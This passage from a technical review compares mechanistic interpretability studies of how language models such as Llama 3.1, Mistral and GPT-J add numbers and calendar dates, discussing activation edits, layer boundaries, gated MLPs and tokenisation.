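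Yan then switched off attention in every layer from a given one to the last. Starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy from 100% to about zero, while starting at layer 18 left it at 99.9% or more. The paper's text puts the boundary at 16 in some places and 17 in others. Yan numbers the layers from 1, so Yan's layer 17 is layer 16 in the other studies, the last layer where Mamidanna and colleagues found transfer.

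However, Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking the final token's attention in layer 15 alone badly hurts performance on every task they tried. If that layer has already moved one of the two numbers, changing the original tokens afterwards should produce a wrong sum, not a 99% success rate. Yan's table gives a single figure for all the early layers, so a drop at the last of them may not show.

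Yan calls the handover a "result-writing boundary", but these tests can't show that the model has written a result by then, because a final token would pass them whether it held 420 or held 120 and 300 separately. In Llama 3.1, *Arithmetic in the Wild* could still swap the starting month and the duration separately just before the layer 18 MLP, so on calendar questions that model apparently collects its inputs and combines them a little later.

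The answer becomes readable as a word even later in the network. Mamidanna and colleagues applied Llama 3's output weights to the final token's vector at each layer, a method called the logit lens. The correct sum started to appear regularly among the top three candidates around layer 24.

### Editing the inputs and editing the answer

Haim and McNamee compared early and late edits on the same tasks in three models. Besides the month and weekday questions, they used a clock task: "Let's do some clock math. Two hours from three o'clock is". The models' unedited accuracies were:

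| Model | Months | Days | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 85% | 59% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70% | 77% | 76% |

They change an input by adding the difference between two average vectors, not by rotating it. They edit the answer in the same way at the final token, averaging over prompts grouped by the model's own prediction. To change an answer from May to June, they add the average final-token vector for prompts the model answered with "June" and subtract the average for those it answered with "May".

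In all three models and on all three tasks, edits to the inputs had their main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and edits to the final token had theirs in the last third. Within each model, the estimated crossover between the two varied across tasks by no more than 2.5% of the depth, which is less than one layer.

Two thirds of the way through a 32-layer model is about layer 21, well after the copying in layers 15 to 17. The difference probably arises because Haim and McNamee define the crossover as the layer where the effects of the two edits are closest. Between the copying and the appearance of the answer, neither edit should do much, so their effects would be closest somewhere in that gap. The two-thirds figure is therefore not a good guide to the last layer at which an input edit works.

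They also tested direction and length separately. Their "angular" edit changes the direction of the entire activation vector, not the phase of a month on its circle. It gives the original vector the average direction of the target's vectors and preserves its length. The length-only edit keeps the original direction and rescales the vector to the target's average length.

Changing only a vector's length did almost nothing anywhere. Changing only its direction worked at the final token in the late layers but largely failed on the input tokens. The late result makes sense because, leaving aside the last normalisation step, doubling the final vector doubles every logit and preserves their order, while a new direction can change which answer has the highest logit.

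The failure on the input tokens is harder to explain. Giving a January vector the average direction for February should produce something close to an average February vector. Each layer also rescales vectors to a standard length before processing them, so its computation depends almost entirely on their direction. The edit does erase any other information in the January vector, but so does the circle edit by Engels and colleagues, which worked well in the early layers of Mistral and Llama 3. Haim and McNamee conclude that the late layers use direction in a way the early layers don't, but their claim about the early layers needs an explanation of why this edit failed when the circle edit worked.

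### The models side by side

In the next table, "untested" means that the study in that row did not try the experiment on that model.

| Experiment and measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the starting day on its circle: average logit gap between old and new answers, lower is better (Engels and colleagues) | −2.58, layer 8 | close to whole-vector patching, early layers | untested | untested |
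| Adding the difference between two monthly averages: average shift towards the new answer (Haim and McNamee) | works, first two thirds | untested | works, first two thirds | untested |
| Writing a new number with the helix: share of the real activation's logit gain (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | untested | untested | works, no share given | 86%, best layer |
| Adding 5 to one digit: exact answers (Levy and Geva) | untested | 10–15%, layer 3 | untested | untested |
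| Swapping the starting day in a trained subspace: exact answers (*Arithmetic in the Wild*) | untested | untested | over 95%, layer 18 | untested |
| Setting the phases of the sum: intended month becomes the top answer (Yudin) | untested | untested | 65%, layer 18 | untested |
| Replacing the final token's whole vector: exact answers (Yan) | untested | 100%, from layer 16 | untested | untested |
| Restricting when the numbers can move: share of correct two-number sums kept (Mamidanna and colleagues) | untested | 85%, layers 15–16 | 77%, layers 15–16 | 65%, layers 9–16 |

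The percentages are not comparable between rows. GPT-J's 86% is a share of a rise in one logit, which can occur without changing the model's answer. Llama 3.1's 65% measures changed answers after an edit at ten times the natural size. The two figures therefore do not show that GPT-J depends more on its circles.

No edit has results for both Mistral and GPT-J, so there is no direct evidence on how they differ. The circle edit has not been tried on GPT-J, nor the helix edit on Mistral.

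Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both have 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, but their accuracy on arithmetic differs. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama 3 gets 30% of problems of the form A − B + C right and Llama 3.1 gets 98%, while on A − B alone Llama 3 gets 90% and Llama 3.1 gets 52%. On almost the same weekday prompt, Engels and colleagues measured 59% accuracy for Llama 3, and Haim and McNamee measured 86% for Llama 3.1. The copying happens at the same depth in both models, but the evidence that Llama 3.1 adds months in base ten may not apply to Llama 3.

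### Gated and simple MLPs

Kantamneni and Tegmark offer one explanation for why the helix for the sum works less well in Llama 3.1 than in GPT-J and Pythia. In GPT-J, a neuron takes one weighted sum of the activation x and passes it through a fixed curve σ:

σ(u · x)

Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron takes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

σ(g · x) × (u · x)

Kantamneni and Tegmark hypothesize that the extra multiplication lets Llama learn methods that GPT-J doesn't have, but they did not test this.

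The evidence from inside Llama 3.1 is mixed. On calendar questions, most of its addition neurons split the two inputs between their two weighted sums, but none does so on plain addition, where Kantamneni and Tegmark saw the weaker helix. Gating should make the Clock's multiplication easier, so gating alone gives little reason to expect Llama to use the Clock less.

Comparing these models can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways. Llama 3.1 had tens of times as much training text as GPT-J. GPT-J also runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so an MLP can't use that layer's attention output until the next layer. A fair test would require training two models that differ only in the gate and patching the same helix into both, but none of these studies did that.

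### Whole numbers and single digits

Tokenisation is another possible reason. GPT-J has a single token for each number up to 361 and Llama for each number up to 999, while Mistral, Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that a model such as Gemma 2 9B must need extra steps to combine the digits. That seems likely, but they didn't examine such a model. Mamidanna and colleagues left out Qwen and Gemma because their method needs each number to be a single token.

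Fu and colleagues tested how tokenisation affects the formation of circles during training, but not how it affects edits. They trained models from scratch only on addition. When the numbers took up several tokens, the model had to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations. When each number was a single token, whether circles formed depended on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Each token in the multi-token case can hold up to three digits, so this case differs from splitting numbers into single digits.

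Tokenisation can't explain much about the input edits on calendar questions, because the prompts spell out the durations and each day or month is a single token. Tokenisation could still affect how the models do the addition. Llama 3.1 turns August into 8 and reuses its mechanism for whole-number tokens, but Mistral may have no equivalent mechanism. Nobody has tested this by running the swaps between addition and calendar questions on Mistral.

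Splitting numbers into digits affects what an experiment measures in Gemma 4 12B. Some of the directions that Juan and colleagues edited in this model act only when it writes the second digit.

### Does accuracy explain the differences?

Since even a perfect edit reproduces a model's usual mistakes, exact-answer rates can differ between models without any difference in mechanism.

A model's accuracy might also indicate how consistently it uses one method. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest this for Llama 3 on A − B + C problems. The full model gets few of them right, and the restricted version kept only 31% of those correct answers. Llama 3.1 is good at these problems, and its restricted version kept 97%.

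The other results don't follow that pattern. GPT-J gets 56% of two-number sums and 32% of multiplications right, but the restricted model kept 65% of the correct sums and 79% of the correct multiplications. Llama 3.1 also kept more of its correct answers on A − B, where it is right about half the time, than on A + B, where it is right 95% of the time.

A model's accuracy on the task seems to matter even less for where edits work. Haim and McNamee studied nine combinations of model and task, with accuracy ranging from 59% to 95%. In all nine, edits to the input worked in early layers and edits to the answer worked in late layers.
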